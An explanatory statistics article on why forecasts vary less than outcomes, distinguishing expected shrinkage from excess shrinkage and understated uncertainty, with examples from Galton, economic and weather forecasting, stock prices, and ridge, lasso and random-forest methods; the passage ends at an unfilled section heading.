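# Why Predictions Vary Less Than Outcomes, and How to Detect and Correct It

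## What it means for predictions to spread less than outcomes

Predictions usually vary less than the outcomes they predict. Forecasts of economic growth often vary less than growth itself. Temperature forecasts from a statistical formula include fewer very hot and very cold days than occur, and a model that estimates people's ages from brain scans tends to overestimate young people's ages and underestimate old people's. Statisticians call this pull toward the average shrinkage. Part of it belongs in every good forecast, and removing that part makes the errors larger. Another part is a mistake that a forecaster can measure and correct.

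### A school that predicts exam marks

Suppose a school predicts each pupil's mark in a final exam from the term's coursework. The marks average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The predictions also average 50, but their standard deviation is only 6. The correlation between marks and predictions is 0.6, and the errors (mark minus prediction) have a standard deviation of 8.

The outcome, y, is the mark a pupil actually gets, and the point prediction, ŷ, is the single number the school forecasts for that pupil. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. The marks have a variance of 100 and the predictions a variance of 36. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the marks, so it is 10 marks for the outcomes and 6 for the predictions. If both follow a bell curve, about 95 in 100 outcomes lie between 30 and 70, and about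 95 in 100 predictions lie between 38 and 62.

Correlation, written r, measures how closely predictions and outcomes follow a straight line, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect rising one. The mean squared error, or MSE, is the average of the squared differences between outcome and prediction. Here it is 8², or 64. Predicting 50 for everybody would give an MSE of 100, so using the coursework removes 36 percent of the squared error. That share is R², and for a best-fit linear forecast it equals the correlation squared (0.6² = 0.36). The variance of the predictions (36) plus the variance of the errors (64) equals the variance of the marks (100).

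The school could also give a forecast distribution, which assigns probabilities to all the marks a pupil might get. For a pupil whose point prediction is 62, a sound distribution has a standard deviation of 8 and is centred on 62, the conditional mean, which is the average mark among pupils with the same coursework. If the distribution is bell-shaped, it puts 95 percent of the probability between about 46 and 78.

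### One property and two faults

In the example, the predictions have a standard deviation of 6 and the marks have a standard deviation of 10. Pupils predicted to score 62 average 62, and pupils predicted to score 44 average 44. A forecast like this is calibrated, which means it is right on average among cases that received the same forecast. The gap in variance between calibrated predictions and outcomes is called expected shrinkage. This gap is not a flaw, because the missing variation comes from things the coursework does not reveal, such as which questions came up or who slept badly, and guessing at them would only add error.

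The same forecast looks much worse when pupils are grouped by their marks. Pupils who scored 70 had an average prediction of about 57, and pupils who scored 30 had one of about 43. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, show that for ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a line, regressing the predictions on the outcomes gives a slope equal to R². Here that is 0.36, so a mark 20 points above average goes with a prediction only 7.2 points above it. Lee and Chen call this a bias, which is fair as long as the reader remembers that it is measured among pupils with the same mark, and no one can group pupils that way before the exam. Among pupils with the same prediction, the average mark equals the prediction.

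Now suppose the school halves every prediction's distance from 50. The pupil predicted to score 62 is now predicted to score 56, and the predictions' standard deviation drops to 3. Pupils predicted to score 56 still average 62 in the exam, so the forecast is now wrong on average for everyone it places away from the middle. This is excess shrinkage, which means that predictions are closer to the average than their information warrants. It is a fault because the MSE has risen from 64 to 73, and the school could bring it back down using the coursework it already has, by doubling the distances again. The correlation is still 0.6, so anyone who checks only the correlation will miss the problem.

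The remaining fault is understated uncertainty. Say the school keeps its good prediction of 62 but gives a standard deviation of 4 when the true figure is 8. Its 95 percent interval then runs from about 54 to 70, and roughly a third of the marks fall outside it instead of the expected one in twenty. Such a forecast distribution is underdispersed, and its probabilities are wrong even when the point prediction is good.

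An easy way to make this error is to confuse uncertainty about an average with uncertainty about a person. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) works through a regression of women's weight on height. For women 160 cm tall, the estimated mean weight is 58.69 kg, with a 95 percent interval of 58.50 to 58.88 kg. The 95 percent interval for one such woman's weight is 37.1 to 80.3 kg, more than a hundred times as wide. Both calculations are correct, but a forecaster who used the narrow interval to predict one woman's weight would almost always be wrong.

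Forecasts can have either fault without the other. The standard deviation of 6 describes how predictions differ from pupil to pupil, while the marks one pupil might get have a standard deviation of 8. So even if no prediction is above 65, the predictions don't rule out a 75 for any pupil.

### Galton and the heights of children

The oldest well-known case concerns inherited height. The English scientist Francis Galton reported the heights of 928 adult children of 205 couples in his 1886 paper *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*. He multiplied every woman's height by 1.08 to put the sexes on one scale, and averaged each couple's heights into a "mid-parent" height. Children of tall couples tended to be tall and children of short couples short, but on average they were only two-thirds as far from the population's middle height of 68¼ inches as their mid-parent was.

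Galton built a machine of pulleys and weights to make forecasts from this rule. The user set two weights to the mother's and father's heights, and a third weight moved to the most probable height of a son or daughter. Galton made that weight 3 inches long so that there was an even chance of the child's height falling between its upper and lower edges. For a couple 3 inches above the middle, the machine would predict a child's height 2 inches above it, with an even chance of the height being between half an inch and 3½ inches above. The machine therefore gave both a point prediction, shrunk by a third, and a simple forecast distribution.

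Galton used the same arithmetic for heights as in the school example. Half the population lay within 1.7 inches of the middle, and half the children of similar couples lay within 1.5 inches of their own group's average. His equation was (2/3)² × 1.7²/2 + 1.5² = 1.7², where the division by 2 reflects the averaging of two parents. The predicted part, 0.64, plus the remainder, 2.25, equals the total, 2.89. Parents' heights therefore accounted for about 22 percent of the variance, and the predictions had less than half the spread of the actual heights. The equation also explained why the population does not collapse toward the average if each generation regresses, which had puzzled him. The scatter of children around their predicted heights exactly replaces the spread lost to regression.

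Galton explained the two-thirds by heredity. He argued that a child inherits partly from remote ancestors, whose average is ordinary, and that this dilutes the parents' contribution. But his own table also showed that the parents of an exceptionally tall man deviated from the middle by only a third as much as he did. Senn (2011) insists in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean* that the effect is statistical and not genetic, since children do not pass their height to their parents. Any two imperfectly correlated measurements behave this way, whichever one the forecaster starts from.

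Lane explains in *Regression Toward the Mean* that predictions vary less than outcomes because people with very high test scores tend to be both more able and luckier than average, and only the ability carries over to the next test. When scores are measured in standard deviations from the average, the best linear prediction is the known score times r, the correlation between the two scores. The mathematics and verbal parts of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, have a correlation of 0.835, so a student 1.6 standard deviations above average in mathematics gets a verbal prediction of 1.34. In the school example, a pupil whose coursework is 2 standard deviations above average gets a predicted mark of 62, which is 1.2 standard deviations above average.

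People who overlook this find effects that are not there. Senn simulated the blood pressure of 1,000 untreated people on two occasions, with a correlation of just under 0.8 between the two readings. The 285 people with high readings the first time averaged more than 2 mmHg lower the second time. A clinic that followed up only those 285 would have credited its care with the drop.

### Test scores, weather and the economy

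Stigler recounts in a 1990 article on shrinkage that in 1923 the educational psychologist Truman Kelley proposed estimating a person's true ability by moving their observed test score toward the average, because part of any extreme score is measurement error.

By the late 1950s the US Weather Bureau was computing temperature forecasts by regression, and the forecasts seldom reached the extremes that people cared about most. *Objective Prediction of Daily Surface Temperature* (Klein, Crockett and Dunn, 1965) describes a correction that stretches the forecasts until they vary about as much as the observed temperatures. Its winter equation for Indianapolis, for example, includes a factor of 1.28, the reciprocal of the equation's correlation of about 0.78. The stated purpose was to make the forecasts more acceptable to most consumers.

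Economists noticed the gap as a tendency to forecast too little change. Theil (1960), in *Forecasting in Its Relation to Government Policy-Making*, compared 134 forecasts by the Dutch Central Planning Bureau for 1949 to 1955, excluding 1952, with the actual outcomes. The Bureau got the direction right but underestimated the change in 65 percent of cases, and got the direction right but overestimated it in 24 percent. On average, the predicted change was 70 percent of the actual one. Theil called this a bias, but the 70 percent figure alone doesn't show that the Bureau did anything wrong, because it is an average among cases with the same outcome. The school's faultless forecast scores only 36 percent by that measure. One of Theil's other comparisons is more informative. When two other economists fed the Bureau's model the true values of outside inputs such as import prices, underestimates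 fell to 44 percent and overestimates rose to 37 percent, so most of the tendency to underestimate change had come from forecasting those inputs.

Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, called the underestimation of changes "systematic and repeatedly observed" and showed that it isn't always a sign of bad forecasting. If forecasts of change are right on average and their errors are unrelated to the forecasts, the predicted changes must vary less than the actual ones. Bad forecasting can also produce underestimates, as seemed to happen in their own data. Forecasters underestimated 43 of 64 increases in US gross national product, yet in six of nine sets of forecasts the predicted changes varied more than the real ones. Mincer and Zarnowitz traced the shortfall mainly to cautious guesses about growth in series that kept rising. Forecasts can therefore be too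 low on average year after year without varying too little, and a forecaster can correct that error by adding a constant.

### Who is harmed

Whether expected shrinkage causes problems depends on how people use the predictions. For example, anyone who uses point predictions to count extreme outcomes will count too few. If marks and predictions both follow bell curves, about 228 of 10,000 pupils will score above 70, but only about 4 will have a prediction above 70.

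The same mistake can make a flood wall too low. Suppose a river's yearly peak level has the same mean of 50 and standard deviation of 10, and an engineer wants a wall that the river tops in one year out of 100. The right height is about 73. An engineer who works from the predicted peaks, which have a standard deviation of 6, will build the wall to 64, and the river will top it in about 8 years out of 100. The forecasts may be as good as the information allows, but they estimate each year's most likely peak, and the right height for the wall depends on the whole range of peaks.

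Using predictions in place of measurements distorts comparisons between groups as well. Lee and Chen show that if a trait is related to the predictions only through the real outcome, its apparent effect shrinks by the factor R². If R² is 0.36, two groups of pupils who truly differ by 10 marks would differ by only 3.6 in the predictions. Analysts are also likely to be too sure of the result. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) points out that an analysis which treats predictions as observed data leaves out the scatter of real outcomes around them, and so understates the variance.

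Shrinkage does not harm other uses of predictions. A teacher who wants the best single guess for one pupil should use the 62 unchanged. Someone who ranks pupils to decide who gets extra lessons can ignore even excess shrinkage, because pulling every prediction toward 50 by the same proportion does not change their order. Totals over many pupils are also right, because the overpredictions and underpredictions cancel. Theil showed that for a policy-maker with quadratic preferences and linear constraints, the loss from a single wrong forecast grows with the square of its error. Such a policy-maker wants the smallest possible MSE, and adding spread to the predictions would make their decisions worse.

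## Why the best forecast varies less than the outcome

In the school example, the variances of the predictions and the errors add up to the variance of the marks (36 + 64 = 100) because the school predicts the conditional mean for each pupil. Conditional means always vary less than the outcomes unless the available information fully determines every outcome. The proof has two steps and doesn't assume normal distributions or linear relationships.

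### The conditional mean has the smallest squared error

Write x for what the forecaster knows about a case, such as a pupil's coursework. E stands for an expected value, an average weighted by probability, so E[y|x] is the average outcome among cases with the same x. Call it m for short. Now suppose the forecaster predicts some other number, c, for all of these cases. The error y − c equals (y − m) + (m − c), and squaring it gives

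(y − c)² = (y − m)² + 2(m − c)(y − m) + (m − c)².

Average this over all the cases with the same x. The middle term vanishes, because m − c is the same number for every case and the deviations y − m average zero. That leaves

E[(y − c)²|x] = Var(y|x) + (m − c)².

Var(y|x) is the variance of the outcomes among cases with the same x, and it doesn't depend on c. The term (m − c)² is zero when c equals m and positive otherwise, so the conditional mean m minimizes expected squared error at every value of x, and therefore overall.

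Suppose three pupils with the same coursework score 54, 62 and 70. Predicting their average, 62, for each gives an MSE of 42.7. Predicting 66 for each gives 58.7. The extra 16 is the square of the 4-mark gap between 66 and the average.

Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, note that the conditional mean is also the best forecast under a whole family of error measures called Bregman losses. Some of these penalize overprediction and underprediction unequally. Absolute error is not a Bregman loss, and the best forecast under it is the median.

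In practice, forecasters don't know the conditional mean. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, notes that the theory is well developed for a model that matches the process generating the data in an unchanging world, but that much less is known when the model is wrong and the economy shifts. The results below describe an ideal forecast, and a real one may differ from it.

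### Splitting the variance

Let e be the error that remains after predicting the conditional mean, so that y = E[y|x] + e. At every value of x the errors average zero. They therefore have no correlation with the predictions, and the variance of a sum of uncorrelated quantities is the sum of their variances:

Var(y) = Var(E[y|x]) + E[Var(y|x)].

By the law of total variance, Var(y) = Var(E[y|x]) + E[Var(y|x)]. The first term is the variance of the predictions. The second is the variance left unexplained among cases that look identical to the forecaster, averaged over x.

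For example, two pupils with weak coursework score 36 and 52, and two with strong coursework score 48 and 64. The overall average is 50, and the squared distances from it (196, 4, 4 and 196) average 100, which is the variance of the marks. The school predicts each pair's average, 44 for the weak pair and 56 for the strong pair. Each prediction is 6 from the overall average, so the predictions have a variance of 36. Each mark is 8 from its own pair's average, which accounts for the remaining 64.

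Since the remainder can't be negative, the predictions can't have a larger variance than the outcomes. The two variances are equal only if x determines the outcome exactly. If x carries no information about the average outcome, every pupil gets a prediction of 50, so the predictions don't vary.

Better information moves variance from the errors into the predictions. If the school adds a mock exam and the errors' variance falls from 64 to 36, the predictions' variance must rise from 36 to 64, and their standard deviation from 6 to 8. Among forecasts that use their information perfectly, the more accurate one always varies more.

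The law describes the whole population of cases a forecaster could face. In a class of ten pupils, good predictions can by chance vary more than the marks.

### Why the ratio equals the correlation

For a straight-line forecast, the gap depends only on the correlation. The best-fit line predicts the average outcome plus b times the distance of x from its own average, where b = r × SD(y)/SD(x) and SD means standard deviation. Multiplying x by b multiplies its standard deviation by the size of b, so SD(x) cancels:

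SD(ŷ) = |r| × SD(y).

In the school example, this gives 0.6 × 10 = 6. Squaring both sides of the formula shows why R² equals r² for such a forecast. The split into predictions and errors holds for the best-fit line even when the true relation is curved, because least squares makes the errors uncorrelated with x.

von Storch (1999), in *On the Use of "Inflation" in Statistical Downscaling*, derives the same gap for climate scientists who estimate local weather from large-scale patterns such as air pressure. He writes local weather as y = ax + e, where x is the large-scale pattern and e is independent of it. The usual estimate is ax, so it lacks the variance of e. He considers this loss meaningful, because the large-scale state doesn't fix the local weather. Two very similar weather situations have produced markedly different rainfall. Regional climate models also drift apart when scientists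 run them twice with identical large-scale input and slightly different starting conditions. No formula that uses only the large-scale input could tell those two runs apart.

### What happens to extremes

The school predicts far fewer marks above 70 than its pupils get, because 70 is 2 standard deviations above the average for the marks but 3.3 above it for the predictions. In general, a threshold z standard deviations from the average for the outcomes is z/r standard deviations from it for the predictions. The tails of a bell curve thin out very fast, so a modest loss of spread removes most of the extreme predictions.

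| | Above 60 | Above 70 | Above 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| Predictions, r = 0.9 | 13.3% | 1.3% | 0.04% |
| Predictions, r = 0.8 | 10.6% | 0.6% | 0.009% |
| Predictions, r = 0.6 | 4.8% | 0.04% | 0.00003% |

Even at a correlation of 0.9, predictions above 80 are only a third as common as marks above 80. At 0.6, fewer than one prediction in three million is above 80, although more than one pupil in a thousand scores that high.

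The school's forecast distributions still include high marks. A pupil with a prediction of 62 has a 16 percent chance of scoring above 70, and a pupil with a prediction of 50 has a 0.6 percent chance. If the school averages these chances over all its pupils, it gets 2.3 percent, which is the correct share of pupils scoring above 70, but it can't tell which pupils they will be.

### Muth and the expectations of firms

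Economists met the same gap in surveys of what firms expected. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, started from two findings. Averaged over an industry, firms' expectations were as accurate as elaborate systems of equations, yet they generally underestimated the changes that took place. Muth explained both by supposing that expectations are essentially the predictions of the relevant economic theory, and he called such expectations rational. In that case

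outcome = expectation + error,

where the error has no relation to the expectation. The outcome then contains all the variation in the expectation and the error's variation on top.

Researchers had regressed expectations on outcomes and found slopes between 0 and 1. Under Muth's equation, that slope must be Var(expectation)/Var(outcome), which is below 1 whenever there is any error. Muth credited Bossons and Modigliani with noticing this. In the school example, the ratio is 36/100, which is the outcome slope of 0.36 from the previous section.

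A firm's errors in forecasting next year's price come from events it couldn't foresee. These errors are part of the outcome, so outcome = expectation + error, and outcomes vary more than expectations. If firms instead knew the outcome and reported it with random mistakes, then expectation = outcome + error would hold, and expectations would vary more than outcomes. Because forecast errors are part of the outcome, they are also strongly related to it. In the school example the correlation between error and mark is 0.8, which is why high marks look underpredicted.

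The surveys did provide evidence against the rival "cobweb" model. In that model, farmers expect this year's price to continue, so a high price leads them all to produce more and the price falls. Expectations and outcomes then move in opposite directions, which should make the slope negative. The surveys are much weaker evidence for rationality, because faulty forecasts can also give slopes between 0 and 1. The school's slope would be 0.18 if it halved each prediction's distance from 50, and 0.72 if it doubled that distance.

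In one of Muth's models, where disturbances to a market are unpredictable and nobody can store the product, the rational forecast is the equilibrium price every year, however much actual prices vary. When speculators can store the product, a shock in one year also affects the next year's price. The expected gap between next year's price and equilibrium is then a fixed fraction, between 0 and 1, of this year's gap.

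### Why long-range forecasts go flat

The same rule, with a fixed fraction carried forward each period, shows what happens as forecasters look further ahead. Measure y as a distance from its long-run average and suppose that

y(t) = φ × y(t−1) + ε(t),

where φ is between 0 and 1 and ε is a new, unpredictable shock each period. This is a first-order autoregression. Applying the rule h times gives a y that is φ^h times today's value plus a weighted sum of the h shocks still to come. Nobody can predict the shocks, so the best forecast for h steps ahead is φ^h times today's value. Its variance is φ^(2h) times the variance of the outcome. The table follows a series with φ = 0.8 that currently stands 10 units above its average.

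| Steps ahead | Forecast distance from average | Forecast variance, share of outcome variance | Error variance, share of outcome variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 64% | 36% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 41% | 59% |
| 3 | 5.1 | 26% | 74% |
| 5 | 3.3 | 11% | 89% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 99% |

On a chart, these forecasts move toward the average and then flatten out. The series will be just as volatile in ten steps' time as it is now, though readers often take the flat stretch as a prediction of calm. The forecasts flatten because the forecaster has run out of information about which way the series will go. With φ = 0.5, the value Patton and Timmermann use in simulations designed to resemble quarterly US inflation, the forecast's variance is 25 percent of the outcome's at one quarter ahead and less than half a percent at four.

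Patton and Timmermann prove that the pattern holds beyond autoregressions. A forecaster who predicts the same quarter again later has all the old information and some new, so the best forecast can't have a larger MSE than before. The best forecast's variance and its MSE add up to the variance of the outcome, so the forecast variance can't rise with lead time if the MSE can't fall.

If a forecaster's long-range predictions vary more than the short-range ones, something is wrong. This check doesn't need the outcomes, which helps with statistics such as economic growth that agencies keep revising for years. In an example from Patton and Timmermann, each value depends mostly on the value two periods earlier. A forecaster who fits a separate formula for each lead time, using only the latest value, gets one-step forecasts with 25 percent of the outcome's variance and two-step forecasts with 72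 percent. The one-step formula leaves out the most useful number available, the value just before the latest.

They applied the check to the Greenbook, the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for the US central bank's policymakers, using data from 1981 to 2000 and lead times from the current quarter to five quarters ahead. They found no significant violation for economic growth or consumer prices. For the GDP deflator, a broad measure of prices, forecast variance rose with lead time, and the test rejected optimal forecasting (p = 0.026) in a sample of 79 quarters. The rejection disappeared (p = 0.55) in a sample of 89 quarters, which had more short-range forecasts from the volatile early years and more long-range ones from the end, so the evidence of a fault in the forecasts' variance is thin. The Greenbook had other problems, though, because a combination of all the paper's tests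 rejected optimal forecasting for all three series in both samples.

The samples matter because the argument assumes that the series' variance stays constant. US growth became much steadier around 1984, so a forecast made in 1982 could easily have a larger expected error for 1983 than for 1985. Patton and Timmermann avoid this problem by comparing forecasts of the same quarter made at different times.

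The test can also miss faults. A forecaster who halved every prediction's distance from the average, at every lead time, would pass because the variances would still fall in the right order. In simulations with 100 quarters of data, Patton and Timmermann added random noise that grew with lead time, and the test detected it in 45 percent of cases with four lead times and in every case with eight. When the noise was equally large at all lead times, the test detected it in only 6 percent of cases with four lead times and 18 percent with eight. Mincer and Zarnowitz's regression of outcomes on predictions can detect some faults that this test misses, and vice versa.

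### Stock prices that vary more than their outcomes

If predictions vary more than the outcomes in the long run, they can't be conditional means. Shiller (1981), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?*, used this to test a standard model of the stock market, in which a share's price is the best available forecast of the present value of its future dividends. Present value is the sum of those dividends, each discounted for the time it takes to arrive, and the model keeps the discount rate constant. Decades later, an economist can calculate the present value from the dividends that companies paid. The price is the prediction and this value is the outcome, so if the model is right, prices should vary less than the values do.

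Shiller adjusted both series for inflation and removed their long-run growth. For the Standard and Poor's index from 1871 to 1979, prices had a standard deviation of 50.1 and the values only 9.0. For 30 large companies in the Dow Jones index from 1928 to 1979, the figures were 355.9 and 26.8. Prices therefore varied about 6 and 13 times as much as the values, when the model implies they should vary less. Shiller compared this to a local weather forecaster whose forecasts swung like the prices while the actual temperatures stayed as smooth as the values.

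The model could still hold if the discount rate changes, since prices fall when investors demand higher returns. Shiller calculated that, to explain the Standard and Poor's series this way, the expected real interest rate would need a standard deviation of at least 4.4 percentage points. It would then normally range from about −4 to 13.5 percent, varying much more than even ordinary interest rates, which include inflation, had.

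The main objection, made by Marsh and Merton (1986) in *Dividend Variability and Variance Bounds Tests for the Rationality of Stock Market Prices*, is to Shiller's assumption that dividends fluctuate around a fixed trend. Shiller needed this assumption because he observed only one history of dividends and used its variance to estimate the variance across all the histories investors might have faced. If dividends wander without returning to a trend, they have no fixed variance to estimate, and a century of smooth dividends is little evidence of what investors could reasonably have feared. Shiller had already conceded that the market might have rightly feared large movements that never came, but he doubted it because they would have had to be many times larger than the fall in dividends during the Great Depression.

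A later test, in *Dividend Innovations and Stock Price Volatility*, compares the surprises in prices with the surprises in dividends, using a limit that holds even if both series wander without returning to a trend. In long runs of US data, the variance of the price surprises was as much as twenty times its limit. Anghel and Caraiani (2021), in *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So*, repeated Shiller's analysis and closely reproduced the results for the index. In data from 1963 to 2018, they found that the excess volatility was smaller but still strong.

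The case against the simple model therefore withstands the main objection. But the model assumes both that investors forecast dividends well and that the discount rate is constant, and the tests reject only the combination. Investors who forecast dividends well could produce the same prices if their required returns varied a great deal.

### Intuitive predictions

People who predict by intuition also tend to make predictions that vary too much. Kahneman and Tversky (1973) state in *On the Psychology of Prediction* that predictions should vary less when the information they are based on is less accurate. They asked three groups of volunteers to predict the grade averages of ten imaginary students, given one percentile score for each student.

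One group heard that the score was the student's rank in grade average, so they only had to convert one scale into another. Their predictions had a standard deviation of 0.91 grade points. Another group heard that the score came from a test of mental concentration, on which the same person's results could vary a lot with mood and sleep. Their predictions should have stayed much closer to the average, but the standard deviation was 0.87, not significantly different from the first group's. Predictions from a sense-of-humour test varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.69, but even that implied a correlation of about 0.70 between humour and grades, which Kahneman and Tversky considered too high.

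They saw the same thing among experienced officers who selected candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. In more than 200 cases the officers predicted each successful candidate's final grade, and the predicted grades were spread almost exactly like the real ones, except that the officers predicted too few failures. The officers all knew that their predictions had a correlation of only about 0.20 to 0.40 with the results. At those correlations, the predictions should have had 20 to 40 percent of the grades' standard deviation. Predictions that vary as much as the outcomes have an MSE of 2(1 − r) times the variance of the outcomes, or 1.2 to 1.6 times here. The officers would have had a lower MSE if they had predicted the average grade for everyone.

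Many people trained in statistics still don't adjust their estimates toward the average. Kahneman and Tversky told 108 graduate students in psychology that a randomly chosen person had scored 140 on an IQ test, and that a score is the person's true IQ plus a random error. Each student then gave a range that they were 95 percent sure contained the true IQ. Since the average is 100, the range should be centred below 140, for the reason Kelley had given fifty years earlier. Only 24 students centred it below 140, while 73 centred it on 140 and 11 centred it above.

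These results don't mean that people always use too wide a range of answers. Kahneman and Tversky point out that people tend to avoid the ends of any scale, even when only converting numbers from one scale to another. This habit narrows predictions for a reason unrelated to accuracy, so in most of their experiments they compared predictions with other judgments that have the same bias. They also distinguish their tasks from experiments in which people make many predictions and learn the result each time. People in those experiments tend to give different answers to the same input, so their predictions vary roughly as the outcomes do. Their squared errors would be smaller if they always predicted the average outcome for each input.

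## What shrinks predictions more than the information warrants

People who predict by intuition usually shrink their predictions too little, but many statistical methods shrink them more than the information justifies. Regressing the outcomes on the predictions reveals this. The slope, called the recalibration slope, is 1 for a calibrated forecast and above 1 when the predictions are too close to the average. For the school that halved every prediction's distance from 50, the slope is 2.

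### Penalised regression

Ordinary least squares chooses the slope b that makes the sum of squared errors smallest. Ridge regression adds a charge for large slopes. With one predictor, and with x and y as distances from their averages, it minimizes

Σ(y − bx)² + k·b²,

where the forecaster sets the penalty k. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b = Σxy / (Σx² + k),

which is the least-squares slope multiplied by Σx²/(Σx² + k). If Σx² is 20 and k is 5, the slope shrinks by a factor of 0.8, and so does every prediction's distance from the average. With several predictors, the same factor applies to each direction in which the predictors vary together, as *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) sets out, so directions with little variation shrink most.

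The reason to do this is that a small sample gives an unreliable slope. Suppose the school has records for only 20 past pupils, with coursework in standard deviations, so that Σx² is 20. The true slope is 6 marks per standard deviation, and the least-squares estimate has a sampling variance of 64/20 = 3.2. If the school multiplies its estimate by c, the expected squared error of the slope is

c² × 3.2 + (1 − c)² × 36.

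The first term is sampling error and the second is squared bias. Rasmusen (2021), in *Understanding Shrinkage Estimators*, derives the minimum of such an expression step by step. Here the minimum is at c = 36/(36 + 3.2), or about 0.92, which corresponds to a penalty of about 1.8.

The table shows the results if many schools each fit a ridge line to their own 20 past pupils and then use it to predict new pupils' marks. The unavoidable MSE is 64, and the last column shows how much the errors in the slope add to it.

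| Penalty k | Average slope | Variance of predictions | Recalibration slope | Added MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 39.2 | 0.92 | 3.2 |
| 1.8 | 5.5 | 33.1 | 1.00 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 25.1 | 1.15 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 9.8 | 1.84 | 9.8 |

The true conditional means have a variance of 36. Without a penalty, the predictions vary more than that, because errors in the slopes add spread unrelated to the new pupils' marks. With the best penalty they vary less, but the recalibration slope is 1. This lower variance isn't excess shrinkage, because a school with 20 records doesn't know the slope exactly. With 5 records, the best penalty would reduce the variance to about 27. Excess shrinkage starts when the penalty is larger than the best one, and a penalty of 5 is already worse than no penalty.

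Hoerl and Kennard proved in 1970 that some penalty above zero always gives the coefficients a lower expected squared error than the unpenalised fit, as *High heritability does not imply accurate prediction* (2020) recounts. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) estimates the best penalty before any outcomes are available by treating the unknown coefficients of p standardized predictors as random draws with equal variance. The best penalty is then the error variance divided by the variance of a coefficient, or p(1 − R²)/R². The formula gives 1.8 for one predictor with an R² of 0.36, as in the table, and 18 for ten predictors with the same total R².

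The effect fades with more data, because Σx² grows with the number of cases and the best penalty doesn't. With 500 past pupils, a penalty of 1.8 shrinks the slope by less than half a percent.

The lasso, a related method, penalizes the absolute size of the slope, k·|b|. With one predictor, it moves the least-squares slope toward zero by a fixed amount, k/(2Σx²), and stops at zero. If that amount is 1, a slope of 6 becomes 5 and a slope of 0.8 becomes 0. Unlike ridge, the lasso removes weak predictors completely, and it shrinks moderate slopes by a larger proportion than large ones.

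Nobody knows the true slope, so forecasters tune the penalty by cross-validation. They fit the model with several penalties on part of the data, measure the errors on the rest, and keep the penalty that gives the smallest errors. *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning* compares such methods in 1,000 simulations of medical prediction models. Ridge and lasso with standard tuning tended to shrink too much, especially in the smallest samples.

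The tuned penalty also varies a lot by chance. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, found that estimates of the penalty are most uncertain in small samples, where forecasters need it most. *To tune or not to tune* reports that, as a result, the recalibration slopes of penalised models are close to 1 on average but vary widely between small datasets. Two hospitals can therefore use the same method and get one model that shrinks predictions far too much and another that shrinks them too little.

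### Predictions that average past outcomes

A decision tree sorts the training cases into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, and predicts the average outcome of the group that a new case falls into. A random forest averages hundreds of trees, each grown on a random resample of the cases. Nearest-neighbour methods average the outcomes of the training cases most similar to the new one. None of these methods can predict a value above the highest training outcome or below the lowest.

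The shrinkage begins well inside those limits. Suppose the average mark at each coursework score equals that score, and the school has one past pupil at each whole score up to 80. The school predicts a new pupil's mark by averaging the marks of the five past pupils with the nearest scores. For a new pupil with a score of 60, those five have scores from 58 to 62, and their average mark is 60. For a pupil with a score of 80, they have scores from 76 to 80, so the prediction is only 78, because no past pupil scored above 80 to balance the lower scores. If the school had ten times as many past pupils, one at each tenth of a mark, the five nearest scores would be closer to 80 and the prediction would rise to 79.8.

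Malhotra and Karanicolas (2020), in *A Numerical Transform of Random Forest Regressors corrects Systematically-Biased Predictions*, found this bias in random forests trained on seven public datasets. In a dataset of noise from aircraft wing sections, the true values ran from 104 to 140 decibels, but the predictions ran only from 110 to 132. A linear stretch estimated on the training data cut the MSE on new cases from 14.2 to 8.5, so the predictions had shrunk more than the information warranted. The narrower range alone would not have shown this, because some shrinkage is expected. For the output of a power plant, the same correction lowered the MSE only from 12.1 to 11.9, so that forest had little excess shrinkage.

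They also built artificial data in which eight known inputs completely determined the outcome. A perfect forecast would vary as much as the outcomes, but the forest's predictions were too close to the average. To find the cause, they removed features of the forest in turn. Letting each split consider every input didn't help, and neither did replacing the trees with ones that split at random and used all the data. The forest still averaged at least five training cases in each end group. When they grew the trees until each group held one case, the bias disappeared on the training data but came back on new data.

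A random forest can shrink its predictions for new cases because a new case doesn't match any training case exactly, so each tree returns the outcome of a somewhat different one. *Debias Random Forest Regression Predictors* (Chen, Withana Gamage and Ryan, 2022) explains that averaging over the trees therefore amounts to averaging over neighbours. In a simulation with a known true function and an error variance of 1, the paper's forest had an MSE of 6.44 with 200 training cases, of which 4.76 was squared bias. With 2,000 cases the squared bias fell to 1.80. Raising the error variance to 16 hardly changed the bias but made it a much smaller part of the MSE.

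Boosting avoids most of this problem. It also uses trees, but each new tree predicts the errors that the earlier ones left, and the final prediction is a sum that can go beyond the range of the training outcomes. Malhotra and Karanicolas found no sign of the bias in two boosting programs on the artificial data.

A study of real forests shows how easily expected shrinkage can be mistaken for a fault of the method. In *Performance of non-parametric algorithms for spatial mapping of tropical forest structure*, Xu, Saatchi and colleagues (2016) predicted the height of the tree canopy in Gabon from satellite data. Their random forest's predictions were about 5 metres too low where trees were tall and 4.5 metres too high where they were small. But these are average errors among places with similar measured heights, and with an R² of 0.63, even a forecast that made the best possible use of its inputs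 would show errors of this kind. Better inputs reduced the underestimate for tall trees from 8.5 metres with one satellite's images to 5.2 metres with all the inputs. Extra training cases, even about 10,000 of them, couldn't remove the error, which is consistent with expected shrinkage.

### Too few extreme cases

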